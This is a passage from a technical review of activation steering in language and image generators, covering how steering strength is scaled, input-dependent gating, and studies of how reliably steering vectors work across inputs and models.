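With several hundred concepts on one model, the predictor starts to take less computation than fitting each concept separately, at least when the fitting method is a slower one such as LinEAS. At that scale, it may work best to predict the interventions for most concepts and fit separately the few that matter most or whose predicted interventions work poorly.

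If users name concepts on the spot, the delay in fitting each concept matters more than the number of concepts. Users of an interactive image tool won't wait ten minutes for a style, so separate fitting is ruled out even for the first concept. That leaves a predictor or a prompt. A prompt is the better default, but a predictor makes sense if users need to control strength or want to start from a reference picture. A predictor is also much easier to justify if someone else has already trained it, because the user doesn't have to.

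A hypernetwork learns the activations of one particular model, so each new version needs a new training run, and a team that switches models every few months may never use a hypernetwork enough to make up for training it. Wu and colleagues found a partial solution for vectors. They learned a linear transformation from ReFT-r1 vectors in the smaller Gemma to those in the larger one. On concepts not used to learn the transformation, the converted vectors scored 0.541, compared with 0.630 for vectors trained on the larger model. But learning the transformation required thousands of vectors in both models.

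Developers who train their own language models can also build the control in from the start. *Steerable by Design* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model that learned during pretraining to respond to separate steering inputs. At run time, steering with a plain-language description adds no more overhead than a prompt, and the model needs no new examples or fitting for each concept. This approach requires a pretraining run of 500 billion tokens, which only makes sense for developers who were going to train a model anyway.

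## Setting the strength and knowing what it means

Whether users fit an intervention or predict it from a description, they must choose how strongly to apply it. Papers often list strength control as an advantage of steering over prompting, but strength control can mean three things. A strength setting is adjustable if the user can choose its value freely. It is steady if a higher value always gives more of the concept. It is comparable if the same value gives the same amount on another input, concept or model. Steering is adjustable by design, and several methods are steady over a useful range, but no published test discussed here shows that a setting is comparable.

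### Why α has no natural unit

In the basic formula h → h + αv, doubling v and halving α gives the same result, so α can be interpreted only if you know the length of v. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) studied very strong steering at α = 200 with ordinary difference-in-means vectors and at α = 2,000 with vectors scaled to length 1. In Xu's tests, instruction-tuned Gemma models already collapsed at α = 1.5.

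Scaling every vector to the same length solves only part of the problem, because the effect also depends on the activation h. If v has length 10 and is at right angles to h, adding v turns h by 45 degrees when h has length 10, but by less than 6 degrees when h has length 100. Direction matters a lot because transformer layers normalize their input, which largely removes differences in length. Typical activation lengths vary between layers and models, so the same α can be strong in one layer or model and negligible in another.

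*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) points out that the effect of steering also depends on the starting angle between the activation and v. For example, if three activations of length 10 point 150, 90 and 30 degrees away from v, adding the same v turns them by 75, 45 and 15 degrees. A fixed α therefore has different effects on different tokens of the same sentence.

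Researchers usually try many strengths and keep the one that scores best. Expressing α in multiples of a typical activation makes the search easier. Inference-time intervention uses the standard deviation of activations along the direction. AxBench scales most of its directions to length 1, finds the largest activation along each one in a set of test texts, and multiplies it by a chosen factor. A factor of 1 then adds about as much of the direction as the strongest example in those texts contains. Even with this scaling, the best factor differed between concepts.

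Another option is to set an angle instead of a distance. *Angular Steering* (2025) rotates the activation within a plane, defined by two perpendicular directions b₁ and b₂ of length 1. If b₁ is the concept's direction and p is the part of h that lies in the plane, the rotation is

h → h − p + ‖p‖ (cos θ · b₁ + sin θ · b₂)

For example, if p has coordinates (3, 4), its length is 5. Setting θ to 0 degrees changes p to (5, 0), which points fully towards the concept. Setting θ to 90 degrees gives (0, 5), which removes the concept, and 180 degrees gives (−5, 0). The rest of h and the total length of h stay the same. *Selective Steering* (2026), which builds on this method, describes the angle as a continuous control over a behaviour's intensity.

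Angles have a natural unit, and every token's activation ends up at the same angle within the plane. But the angle describes only the activation, so the step from 60 to 30 degrees may add more or less cheerfulness to the text than the step from 90 to 60.

Different scales also make it hard to compare methods fairly. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) sweeps rotations from 0 to 180 degrees and added vectors from α = −10 to 10, but there is no reason to pair a given angle with a given α. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* instead searches for the α at which average alignment with the concept reaches a chosen target, then compares methods at that target, which is a better basis for comparison than equal settings.

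### AxBench's strength curves

In AxBench, Wu and colleagues found that answers became steadily less relevant to the instruction as the strength increased, for every steering method. The concept score rose more or less throughout in later layers, but in earlier layers it rose and then fell, so beyond some point increasing the strength produced less of the concept as well as a less relevant answer.

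The best overall scores were lower at the later layers, although a later layer may seem the better choice for a steady setting. ReFT-r1 scored 0.633 at layer 10 of the smaller Gemma and 0.509 at layer 20. In the larger model it scored 0.630 at layer 20 and 0.401 at layer 31. Difference in means also did worse at the later layer of each model.

When Wu and colleagues clamped a sparse autoencoder feature using factors from 0.4 to 100, small factors had much the same effect as large ones, raising the concept score and lowering relevance. They call this trend odd and do not explain it. A user who lowers the factor to get a milder effect may therefore get a stronger one.

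### Why a word can become more likely and then less likely

Taimeskhanov and colleagues give the first theoretical analysis of steering strength. Their main theorem describes how the probability of each possible next token changes with α. It relies on strong simplifying assumptions:

- The vocabulary divides into separate groups of equal size, and each group is a concept.
- All the tokens in a context belong to one concept. A token is more likely to come next if it belongs to the same concept as the context, and nothing else about the context matters.
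- The model consists of one freely chosen vector h for each context and the final comparison with the output vectors u(y). It has learned the probabilities in its training data perfectly.
- The steering vector is a difference in means.

For each token z, let M(z) be its average log-probability in the positive contexts minus its average log-probability in the negative ones. A high M(z) means that the token is much more typical of the concept. In this model, adding αv raises the token's score by αM(z), apart from a constant that is the same for all tokens, so

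P(z; α) ∝ P(z; 0) · exp(αM(z))

As the steering strength α increases, a token's probability rises while its M is above the average M of the model's current output, and falls once its M is below that average. The average also increases with α, because probability keeps moving towards tokens with a high M. The probabilities of the tokens with the highest M therefore keep rising, while those of the tokens with the lowest M keep falling. Every other token's probability rises to a single peak and then declines. Tokens outside the target concept peak at lower strengths than tokens inside it.

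The table applies the formula to an invented four-word vocabulary in which the target concept is joy. The numbers are probabilities in per cent.

| Word | M | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| joyful | 2 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 29 | 84 |
| happy | 1 | 9 | 15 | 24 | 36 | 14 |
| the | 0 | 60 | 63 | 58 | 32 | 2 |
| tax | −1 | 30 | 19 | 11 | 2 | 0 |

"Happy" loses most of its probability to "joyful" at high strength, even though both words belong to the target concept. Their combined probability rises at every step, from 10% to 18%, 31%, 65% and 98%. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the probability of the target concept as a whole always rises with α in this model, but it follows an S-shaped curve, so equal steps in α do not produce equal steps in the effect. At α = 4 in the table, one word has most of the probability, which may explain why strongly steered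 text repeats itself.

Another theorem shows that steering increases the model's overall error in predicting its training text in proportion to α². The relationship holds only near α = 0, where halving α cuts the added error to about a quarter. This helps explain why light steering can seem almost harmless.

### What the tests on real models confirmed

A real transformer has many more layers after the steering point, and it normalizes the residual stream before choosing a token. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that, at very large α, the steering vector v outweighs everything else in the stream. The output then depends on v and no longer on the prompt, so the prediction error levels off instead of growing without limit.

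The predictions were tested on eleven models, from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3. The steering vectors covered 12 concepts, including joy, evil, lying and mathematics, and each was computed from 500 texts with the concept and 500 without it. The predicted rise and fall appeared across models and concepts. At a strength of α = 200, the most likely next tokens for joy included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter". The models' prediction error rose on both sides of zero strength and levelled off at high strengths, also as predicted.

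This is good evidence for the shapes of the curves but weaker for the explanation. The plots track only the eight tokens most likely at α = 200, so they show little about the rest of the vocabulary. In the theory, the tokens with the highest M dominate at high strength. In real models, this generally held only when Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered the final layer, and most people steer middle layers. When they steered early layers, the dominant tokens were often unrelated to the concept.

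The S-shaped curve for the whole concept also held less reliably. The test used 32 continuations of each of 12 prompts at every strength, and a judge model assessed whether the concept was present. The curves matched the prediction more often than not, and they were cleaner for easy concepts such as joy than for harder ones such as lying. For "evil" in a small Gemma model, the score rose early, dipped and rose again. The judge had counted words like "cold" and "sad" as evil, and stricter instructions removed most of the early rise. So an uneven strength curve can come from the measurement as well as the steering.

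Under its usual instructions, the judge also accepted any related word, even in a sentence that made no sense, so a high score on this test does not mean the text is usable.

To narrow the search for a good strength, Taimeskhanov and colleagues recommend first finding the strength at which the model clearly breaks down, for instance because a few tokens take nearly all the probability or the output stops depending on the prompt. The user then searches only below that limit for the strength that brings out the concept most with an acceptable loss of quality. The theory also predicts that each token's peak depends on the context, which is a reason to vary α with the input.

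### Why λ runs from 0 to 1

The strength λ of a transport map has a more meaningful scale than α, whose only natural reference point is zero. At λ = 0 the model is unchanged, and at λ = 1 the map moves the activations to where they would typically be with the concept present, so data define both ends of the scale.

Users can set λ above 1. Maiorca and colleagues tried values up to 1.5 with HyperTransport, their network for predicting transport maps. Above 1, the style kept getting stronger, but the pictures matched the original prompt less well. The average of the style and prompt-match scores was highest at λ = 1, which supports treating 1 as the normal maximum.

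Setting λ to 0.5 still may not produce half of the style change. It moves each activation halfway to its mapped value, but later layers may respond unevenly to that move. Suppose the full map changes an activation from 1 to 5, and the next layer computes max(a − 3, 0). At λ = 0.5 the activation is 3, so the next layer still outputs 0. At λ = 0.75 it outputs 1, which is half of its output at λ = 1. Real generators contain many such nonlinear steps, and HyperTransport applies the same λ in every layer it steers.

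### HyperTransport's graded-strength test

Maiorca and colleagues tested how well λ controls the strength of a style. They used 32 styles that the hypernetwork had not been trained on, with five prompts for each, and requested each style at 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% strength. For steering, they set λ to the matching fraction. For prompting, they added text such as "50% watercolour style" to the prompt. They also asked an image editor, Qwen-Image-Edit, to apply the same percentage of the style to an unstyled picture. The table shows the average CLIP similarity between the picture and the style's name.

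| Method | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMD2, HyperTransport | 0.196 | 0.202 | 0.225 | 0.263 | 0.307 | 0.98 |
| DMD2, written percentage | 0.281 | 0.289 | 0.289 | 0.286 | 0.294 | 0.27 |
| DMD2 picture, image editor | 0.266 | 0.272 | 0.277 | 0.275 | 0.280 | 0.30 |
| FLUX.2 [klein], HyperTransport | 0.178 | 0.181 | 0.187 | 0.214 | 0.248 | 0.89 |
| FLUX.2 [klein], written percentage | 0.239 | 0.279 | 0.280 | 0.279 | 0.275 | 0.37 |

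A rank correlation of 1 means that every increase in the requested amount raised the similarity score. HyperTransport came close to 1 on DMD2 and was somewhat less consistent on FLUX.2 [klein]. Writing a percentage in the prompt had little effect. Asking for "0%" of a style produced 87% of prompting's full effect on DMD2 and 63% on FLUX.2 [klein], presumably because the prompt still named the style.

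Rank correlation ignores the size of each step, and the steps were far from equal. This is how much of HyperTransport's total effect had appeared at each setting:

| Generator | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.75 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMD2 | 5% | 26% | 60% | 100% |
| FLUX.2 [klein] | 4% | 13% | 51% | 100% |

Setting the slider to the middle gives about a quarter of the measured effect on DMD2 and an eighth on FLUX.2 [klein]. The first quarter of the range has almost no effect. The setting is therefore steady on average, but it isn't proportional to the effect or comparable between the two generators. The DMD2 scores at 25% and 75% are estimates from measurements at neighbouring strengths, but this hardly affects the pattern.

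An application could correct for this by relabelling the slider. Linear interpolation between the scores in the table suggests that DMD2 reaches 25%, 50% and 75% of the effect at λ of about 0.49, 0.67 and 0.84, and FLUX.2 [klein] at about 0.58, 0.74 and 0.87. These values come from scores averaged over 32 styles, so a single style may need different ones. Equal steps in CLIP similarity may also not look equal to a person, and nobody judged the steps in the test.

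Steering clearly outperformed written percentages in this test, but people rarely ask for a milder style in percentages. Maiorca and colleagues did not try phrases such as "a hint of watercolour", and they did not compare λ with scaling a LoRA. On FLUX.2 [klein], HyperTransport at full strength also scored lower than a prompt asking for 25% (0.248 against 0.279). For that generator, a prompt may work better when the user wants a strong style, and steering is more useful for a faint one.

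### Letting the strength depend on the input

Using the same strength for every input steers some text that does not need it. For example, a model steered away from toxicity is also steered when it answers a harmless question. Prompt Steering Replacement adjusts its strength for each token, but the user has to train it as a complete intervention. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2026) instead adds a separate gate to an existing steering method.

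The gate g is a small classifier in each steered layer. For a token's activation h, it computes

g(h) = sigmoid(θ · h + b)

This number is between 0 and 1 and estimates how likely the activation is to come from unwanted text. If T(h) is the result of ordinary steering, the gated version is

h → (1 − g(h)) h + g(h) T(h)

If steering would add 4 to some activation, a gate value of 0.9 adds 3.6 and a gate value of 0.1 adds 0.4.

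Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues fitted the toxicity gate on 32 toxic sentences and 32 neutral control sentences. They averaged the activations within each sentence because they had no labels for individual words, then reduced the averages to five dimensions to avoid overfitting. They used another 32 non-toxic sentences as the target for the steering.

They then measured how far each method could reduce toxicity without doing much harm, allowing perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text) to rise by at most 5% and accuracy on the MMLU exam to fall by at most 3%. The table gives toxicity in per cent at the best strength within these limits, first with uniform steering and then with the gate.

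| Method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 |
| Contrastive activation addition | 13.7 / 8.6 | 4.5 / 3.5 | 14.2 / 9.8 |
| Inference-time intervention | 16.5 / 11.8 | 7.0 / 3.2 | 18.8 / 13.8 |
| LinEAS | 9.8 / 4.0 | 6.5 / 2.3 | 15.6 / 12.8 |

The gate helped in all nine comparisons, probably because it leaves harmless text alone, which lets the user steer toxic text harder before reaching the limits. Training the gate together with LinEAS lowered toxicity further on Gemma, to 0.9% in the best version, but did no better than the separately fitted gate on the two Qwen models. The extra computation is tiny because each gate needs little more than one dot product per token.

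The same idea worked on whole images. In a test on DMD2, the aim was to blur a picture only if it contained a chosen object, such as a banana or a castle. Uniform steering blurred pictures equally whether or not they contained the object, while gated steering mostly affected those that did. The gate usually failed to locate the object within the picture, so the blur spread beyond it.

Gating makes the user's setting harder to interpret. With a transport map, the strength applied to each token is λ multiplied by the token's gate value. At λ = 2, a token with a gate value of 0.5 gets the full map, a strength of 1, and a token with a gate value of 0.9 gets a strength of 1.8, so 1 is no longer a natural maximum for λ. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues tried values up to 10. They also report that the gate's confidence is well calibrated, but this means that its probabilities match how often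 text is toxic, not how severe it is. A sentence that is clearly but mildly rude can get a higher gate value than an ambiguous threat.

### Training for intermediate levels

Most steering methods learn from examples that either show a concept or don't, without training for the levels in between. *DIAL* (2026) presents a method that trains for those levels. The language model stays frozen, and a small added network, called an adapter, learns to edit its activations according to a written instruction and a number α, which specifies how closely the model should follow the instruction.

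The training signal comes from classifier-free guidance, a technique borrowed from image generation. The program runs the model with and without the instruction and combines the two next-token distributions:

P(y; α) ∝ P(y without instruction)^(1 − α) · P(y with instruction)^α

At α = 1, this is ordinary prompting. Lower values weaken the instruction and higher values exaggerate it. Suppose the instruction is to write like Shakespeare, and the only choices are "thou" and "you". If "thou" has a probability of 10% without the instruction and 50% with it, the formula gives 25% at α = 0.5 and 90% at α = 2.

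This formula has the same form as the one for steering in the simplified model above, except that M(y) is now the log of the ratio of y's probability with the instruction to its probability without it. So a single word can again become more likely and then less likely as the strength increases.

Guidance requires two runs of the model for every token, but the adapter learns to reproduce the result in one. During training, the steered model generates its own answers at values of α between 0.5 and 2, so no one has to supply examples. The adapter learns to match the guided distribution at each token of these answers.

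For each token, the adapter predicts a direction u of length 1 and a threshold τ that depends on α. It then moves the activation just far enough to reach the threshold:

h → h + max(τ − h · u, 0) u

If τ is 5, an activation that measures 2 along u moves by 3, and one that already measures 6 does not move. The strength setting is a target level, not a fixed amount to add. A further learned step controls how far the activation's original length is restored.

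On 100 held-out AxBench concepts with the 9-billion-parameter Gemma, the concept score rose smoothly from 0.20 to 1.42, out of a maximum of 2, as α increased from 0.5 to 2. FLAS, which moves activations in several steps, covered little more than half that range when its total time T increased from 0.5 to 2. Telling the model in the prompt to follow the instruction at a given level did not give fine control, and neither did written percentages in image generation.

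The levels are steady in this test. By definition, α = 1 should match prompting, but the adapter reached prompting's concept score of 1.29 only at α = 1.5. How the levels compared with prompting also differed between models. In tests on seven held-out personas, scored from 0 to 100, the Gemma adapter was still slightly below prompting at its highest level (91.4 against 92.5), while the adapters for Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-14B exceeded prompting.

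With the adapter at α = 2, overall quality on AxBench was about the same as with prompting (1.036 against 1.060 on held-out concepts). FLAS scored 0.987 in the same comparison, lower than in its own paper, where answers could be twice as long. The adapter kept 96 to 99% of the unsteered model's output speed in one widely used serving program, compared with 41 to 86% for classifier-free guidance.

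Precise instructions were harder for the adapter to enforce. On 541 prompts whose requirements a program can check, such as answering in a given format, the Gemma adapter alone satisfied 53.8% at α = 2, while prompting satisfied 72.8%. Combining the two at α = 1 satisfied 76.9%. With Llama-3.1-8B, the combination did best at the lowest level, α = 0.5, where it satisfied 78.0% of the prompts. At α = 2 it satisfied only 71.2%, below the 73.6% for prompting alone. A low setting is therefore the better starting point when adding this adapter to an existing prompt.

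## Checking that the effect holds across inputs and models

Steering results are usually averages over many inputs, and a good average can hide inputs on which the intervention does nothing or has the opposite of the intended effect. Suppose a vector changes the log-odds of the desired answer by +3, +3, +2, −1 and −1 on five questions. The average change is +1.2, but the vector made the desired answer less likely on two of the questions. Such reversals are common. When researchers tested difference-in-means vectors on multiple-choice questions about model behaviour, the vectors had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of the questions.

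### How often steering works backwards

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, ran the first large study of whether steering holds across inputs and models. They used 40 datasets, mostly questions written by a language model about political views, personality and attitudes to power or being shut down. Each question has two possible answers, one of which shows the behaviour being tested. For each dataset, they computed a contrastive activation addition vector from 40% of the questions and tested it on another 50%. The two main models were Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat.

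A token's logit is its score before the model turns scores into probabilities. For each question, Tan and colleagues computed

m = logit(answer that shows the behaviour) − logit(other answer)

Tan and colleagues measured m at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line, whose slope is the "steerability". With a slope of 2, raising the strength by 1 raises a 50% chance of the desired answer to 88%. A negative slope means raising the strength makes the desired answer less likely. Earlier papers had reported the average effect over a dataset, but Tan and colleagues also calculated the slope for every question.

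In every dataset the slopes varied widely, and some were negative. For behaviours that were easy to steer, most questions had similar positive slopes. For other behaviours, the questions split into two groups, and in some datasets one group had negative slopes. In several datasets, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the questions. Tan and colleagues repeated the search for the best layer on the worst datasets and nearly always got the same layer, so a poor choice of layer doesn't explain the failures.

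A backward shift is less serious than a wrong answer. If m falls from 3 to 2.5, the probability of the desired answer drops from 95% to 92%, and the model still picks it. The share of answers that change for the worse is therefore smaller than the share of negative slopes. But on questions with negative slopes, increasing the strength lowers m further.

The answer format explained much of the variation in steering's effect between questions in some datasets and little in others. Although Tan and colleagues made A and B the desired answer equally often, the vectors worked better towards one letter, which varied by dataset. Where the answers were "Yes" and "No", steering generally worked better towards "Yes". Balancing the examples does not remove these biases. They affect how far steering moves an answer, whereas language models' familiar tendency to favour a certain letter affects where the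 answer starts.

The same datasets tended to be hard to steer in both models (rank correlation 0.77), and Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. Smaller checks on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma and a 70-billion-parameter Llama gave similar correlations.

A deployed vector also has to work on prompts that its maker never saw. To test this, Tan and colleagues added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, such as "You believe you are being watched by humans". In some cases the system prompt and the user message contained opposite instructions. Datasets that had been easy to steer mostly stayed easy, with rank correlations of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen, but the average effect was weaker, especially for Qwen. Vectors transferred somewhat better between prompts that produced similar behaviour in the unsteered model. This is a drawback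 because people mostly steer to get behaviour that the model doesn't already show.

### Predicting failure from the training examples

Joschka Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, examines whether the examples used to build a steering vector can predict that it will be unreliable. It covers 36 datasets on Llama-2-7B-Chat, with 250 pairs of examples for each vector and 500 test questions. Steering shifted the model's answers opposite to the intended direction on about a third of the test questions, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. An earlier paper, *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), reports the same findings, so the two don't count as independent evidence.

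If the activation differences within the pairs point in similar directions, one vector can represent them all. Cosine similarity measures this:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Braun's first predictor is the average cosine similarity between the individual differences and the steering vector. Cosine similarity does not depend on the vectors' lengths and ranges from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction.

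In the earlier cheerfulness example, the two differences were (3, −1) and (1, 3), and the vector was (2, 1). Each difference has a cosine similarity of 5 / (√10 × √5) ≈ 0.71 with the vector, an angle of 45 degrees. Pairing the same four activations the other way gives differences of (3, 1) and (1, 1). Their average is still (2, 1), but the average similarity rises to 0.97. The average similarity is therefore informative only when the two examples in each pair belong together, as two answers to the same question do.

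The second predictor is how well the vector separates the two sets of examples. Take the dot product of every activation with the vector and compute

d′ = |mean of positives − mean of negatives| / √(½ (variance of positives + variance of negatives))

In the example, the positives score 7 and 5 and the negatives score 2 and 0. The means are 6 and 1 and both variances are 1, so d′ is 5. If the positives scored 11 and 1 and the negatives 6 and −4, the means would be the same but the two sets would overlap, and d′ would be only 1.

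Among the 36 datasets, those with higher values of either measure tended to have larger steering effects and fewer questions that moved backwards. Between 9.5% and 22.5% of questions moved backwards in the six easiest datasets. About half did in the six hardest, which is roughly what a vector unrelated to the behaviour would produce. Braun attributes this to the lack of a single direction that represents these behaviours well. Relative to their average, the lengths of the differences varied about as much in easy datasets as in hard ones, which suggests that the wrong direction is a bigger problem than the wrong strength. These results are correlational and come from one model and one steering method.

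Consistent datasets also need fewer examples. Braun compared vectors computed from random subsets with the vector computed from all 500 pairs. For most datasets, the cosine similarity passed 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150, and the easily steered datasets generally reached these levels with fewer pairs. These similarities are slightly inflated because each subset was part of the 500.

But a stable vector can still steer unreliably. Braun also tried adding instructions or worked examples that encouraged the behaviour in one half of each pair and discouraged it in the other. The differences between the halves then agreed so closely that, in the formats without a fixed answer letter, ten pairs gave a similarity above 0.95 for most datasets, but steering became no more reliable. The differences presumably agreed partly because every pair contained the same two instructions. Across seven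 prompt formats, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on 29% to 43% of questions, and no format was consistently the best. Vectors from different formats tended to succeed on the same datasets but often failed on different questions, so a list of problem inputs for one vector may not apply to another.

This suggests a cheap test before any steering, using activations that the user has already recorded:

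1. Compute the difference for each pair, and average the differences to get the vector.
2. Compute the average cosine similarity with the vector, and d′.
3. Do the same for a few behaviours that are known to steer well or badly on this model, with examples in the same format.
4. If the new behaviour looks more like the failures, rewrite the examples or try splitting the behaviour into narrower ones before spending time on strengths and layers.

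Step 3 is necessary because there is no established pass mark. A rough guide is the average length of the differences divided by the length of the vector, which equals 1 when the differences agree perfectly. In Braun's tests, this ratio was around 2 for the easiest datasets and above 4 for the hardest, but those values come from one layer of one model. Splitting a behaviour is only a suggestion, based on Tan and colleagues' guess that some unsteerable behaviours are really several behaviours under one name.

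### From multiple choice to free text

A multiple-choice test measures one token, while most users want to control whole paragraphs. Multiple-choice and free-text tests generally agreed in the earlier work that Tan and colleagues cite to defend the format, but they sometimes differ. For instance, Bajwa and Poesio's high-stakes vector strongly shifted a model's yes-or-no judgements but changed its writing much less. The bias towards A or B also can't take the same form in free text, though other accidental features may replace it.

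Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, tested difference-in-means vectors on summaries of chat messages, news articles and scientific papers. They computed each vector from 100 pairs of texts and tried 13 models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. They tested each setting on 250 articles not used to compute the vectors. Steering controlled topic, sentiment and reading difficulty on all three datasets and at every model size. Toxicity hardly changed until the strength was high enough to damage the text, probably because of the models' safety training.

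The next table compares steering with prompting on news articles for the smallest Llama. Higher numbers mean more of the topic, a more positive tone, text that is harder to read and more toxicity. For reading difficulty, the "encouraging" prompt and positive steering strengths are meant to produce simpler text.

| Property | Discouraging prompt | Neutral prompt | Encouraging prompt | Steering, strength 1 | Steering, strength 2 |
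|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Sentiment | −0.30 | −0.08 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| Reading difficulty | 7.19 | 6.00 | 5.00 | 4.94 | 5.40 |
| Toxicity | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

At strength 1, steering did about as well as an encouraging prompt, and at strength 2 it had a much larger effect on topic and sentiment. In larger models, steering and prompting were about equally effective. Combining them worked best. With Gemma-3-12B, steering at strength 0.5 plus a matching prompt shifted sentiment as far as steering alone at about 1.5. A lower strength is useful because quality fell sharply above 2.

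The average effect carries over to free text, but reliability on individual inputs is harder to judge from these figures. At strength 1, average sentiment rose by 0.28, while the standard deviation between summaries was 0.5. Sentiment may have fallen in some summaries, but the summaries would vary anyway because the articles do. At strength 2, sentiment became much more uniform (a standard deviation of 0.1), but the standard deviation for reading difficulty doubled from 2.8 to 5.7 and the average moved back towards harder text. Counting the failures would require comparing the steered and unsteered summaries of each article.

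### Changed conditions and other models

Someone who deploys a vector usually sets its strength once and can't retune it for every new kind of request. Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, built a benchmark around this constraint. They choose one strength on separate data, freeze it, and apply three tests with fixed thresholds. The vector must work on ordinary questions, cost no more than two percentage points of accuracy on general exams, and keep at least 80% of its score under the worst of six changes. These changes are:

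- computing the vector from a tenth of the examples
- giving the model a role
- ordering it to follow a stated rule
- labelling the answers 1 and 2 instead of A and B
- translating the question into Chinese
- encoding it in Base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits

All the questions are multiple choice. The fullest results are for refusal and cover four models and two kinds of vector: contrastive activation addition (CAA) and a probe direction, which Ding and colleagues label ITI. None of the eight combinations of model and vector passed the first test. CAA passed the exam test on all four models, while the probe direction passed it on none. Only CAA on Gemma-7B passed the test of changed conditions.

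The underlying numbers are better than these verdicts suggest. Each score in the table is the average probability of the desired answer, and guessing would give 0.5. The last column shows the third test's results recalculated without Base64.

| Model and vector | Unsteered | Steered | Worst share kept, six changes | Worst share kept, without Base64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, CAA | 0.65 | 0.77 | 66% | 82% |
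| Llama-2-7B-Chat, probe | 0.65 | 0.77 | 66% | 77% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat, CAA | 0.67 | 0.75 | 64% | 89% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat, probe | 0.67 | 0.75 | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CAA | 0.62 | 0.66 | 76% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, probe | 0.62 | 0.65 | 75% | 91% |
| Gemma-7B, CAA | 0.42 | 0.58 | 83% | 83% |
| Gemma-7B, probe | 0.42 | 0.64 | 72% | 86% |

Every combination raised the score, but they failed the first test because it also requires a final score of at least 0.70, a gain of at least 0.15 and low variance. Ding and colleagues chose these cutoffs by inspecting development data.

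The results of the third test depend almost entirely on Base64. Without it, seven of the eight combinations would pass. Scores on Base64-encoded questions were all close to 0.5, as they would be if the models couldn't read the questions. A vector that falls to 0.5 keeps 80% of its score only if it started at 0.625 or below, so weak vectors pass more easily. Gemma's CAA vector, for example, started at 0.58 and passed.

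The percentage of the score retained is also too generous a measure, because the score includes whatever the model would have done without steering. When Llama-2-7B-Chat had to follow a stated rule, its CAA score fell from 0.77 to 0.63. That is 82% of the original score, but it is below the 0.65 that the unsteered model gets on ordinary questions. The published stress results don't include unsteered scores, so we can't tell whether steering failed or the new prompt changed the model's behavior. They do show that a score in one prompt format doesn't reliably predict the score in another. By contrast, using a tenth of the examples made little difference for refusal.

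In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested how reliably steering works across models, using up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They studied function vectors and task vectors, which are meant to make a model perform a task, such as giving a country's capital, without examples in the prompt. A function vector is the sum of selected attention heads' average outputs on prompts that contain examples. A task vector is an activation recorded from such a prompt and used to replace the model's own activation at one layer.

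For each of 11 tasks, the benchmark was the same model's accuracy with five examples in the prompt. The table gives the percentage of model–task combinations that reached half of that accuracy and the percentage that reached 90% of it.

| Method | Reached half | Reached 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 20% |
| Function vector, best settings found | 76% | 52% |
| Task vector, best layer | 69% | 35% |

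Even after a search over layers, strengths and numbers of attention heads, function vectors performed clearly worse than prompting in almost half of the cases. The best layer varied widely between models and tasks. For country capitals in one 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the vector had no effect until it included 128 heads, a tenth of the total, although the method is based on the assumption that a handful is enough. Da Silva and colleagues compared the models' architectures and found no feature that explained which models would respond.

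They also tested DoLa, which adjusts next-token probabilities by comparing the last layer with an earlier one. DoLa had looked promising on the first Llama models, but it improved the main truthfulness measure for only two of ten models, one of which was the original Llama.

These methods differ from the concept vectors that Tan and colleagues studied, and the results are averages for each task. They are still a reason for caution about the high rank correlation between models in that study. The correlation shows that the same behaviours are easier to steer in both models, but not that a method or setting that works on one will work on the other.

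### Do newer interventions solve the problem?

Most of this evidence concerns simple averaged vectors, which trained or adaptive interventions may have overtaken. Trained vectors may have the opposite of the intended effect on fewer inputs, because training penalizes every example on which the vector lowers the probability of the desired answer. However, the training loss is an average, so a large gain on most examples can outweigh harm to a few.

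Adapting the strength to the input should help less than adapting the direction, if Braun is right about the cause. A gate can switch steering off where it isn't needed, but it can't correct a vector that points the wrong way. Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR) has the same limit because it varies only the strength along a fixed direction at each layer. FLAS computes a new direction for each token, so in principle it could handle behaviours whose examples point in different directions.

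The headline results for these methods don't show whether the effect holds across inputs. PSR's AxBench score of 1.12 on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma is an average on a scale that ends at 2, so as many as 44% of the answers could have scored zero. Prompting's average is slightly lower, so a few more of its answers could have. AxBench is also badly suited to detecting when steering reduces a concept it should increase, because most of its concepts would be absent from the unsteered answer anyway. Toxicity rates can hide backward effects too, because an answer that steering makes toxic can cancel out one that it repairs.

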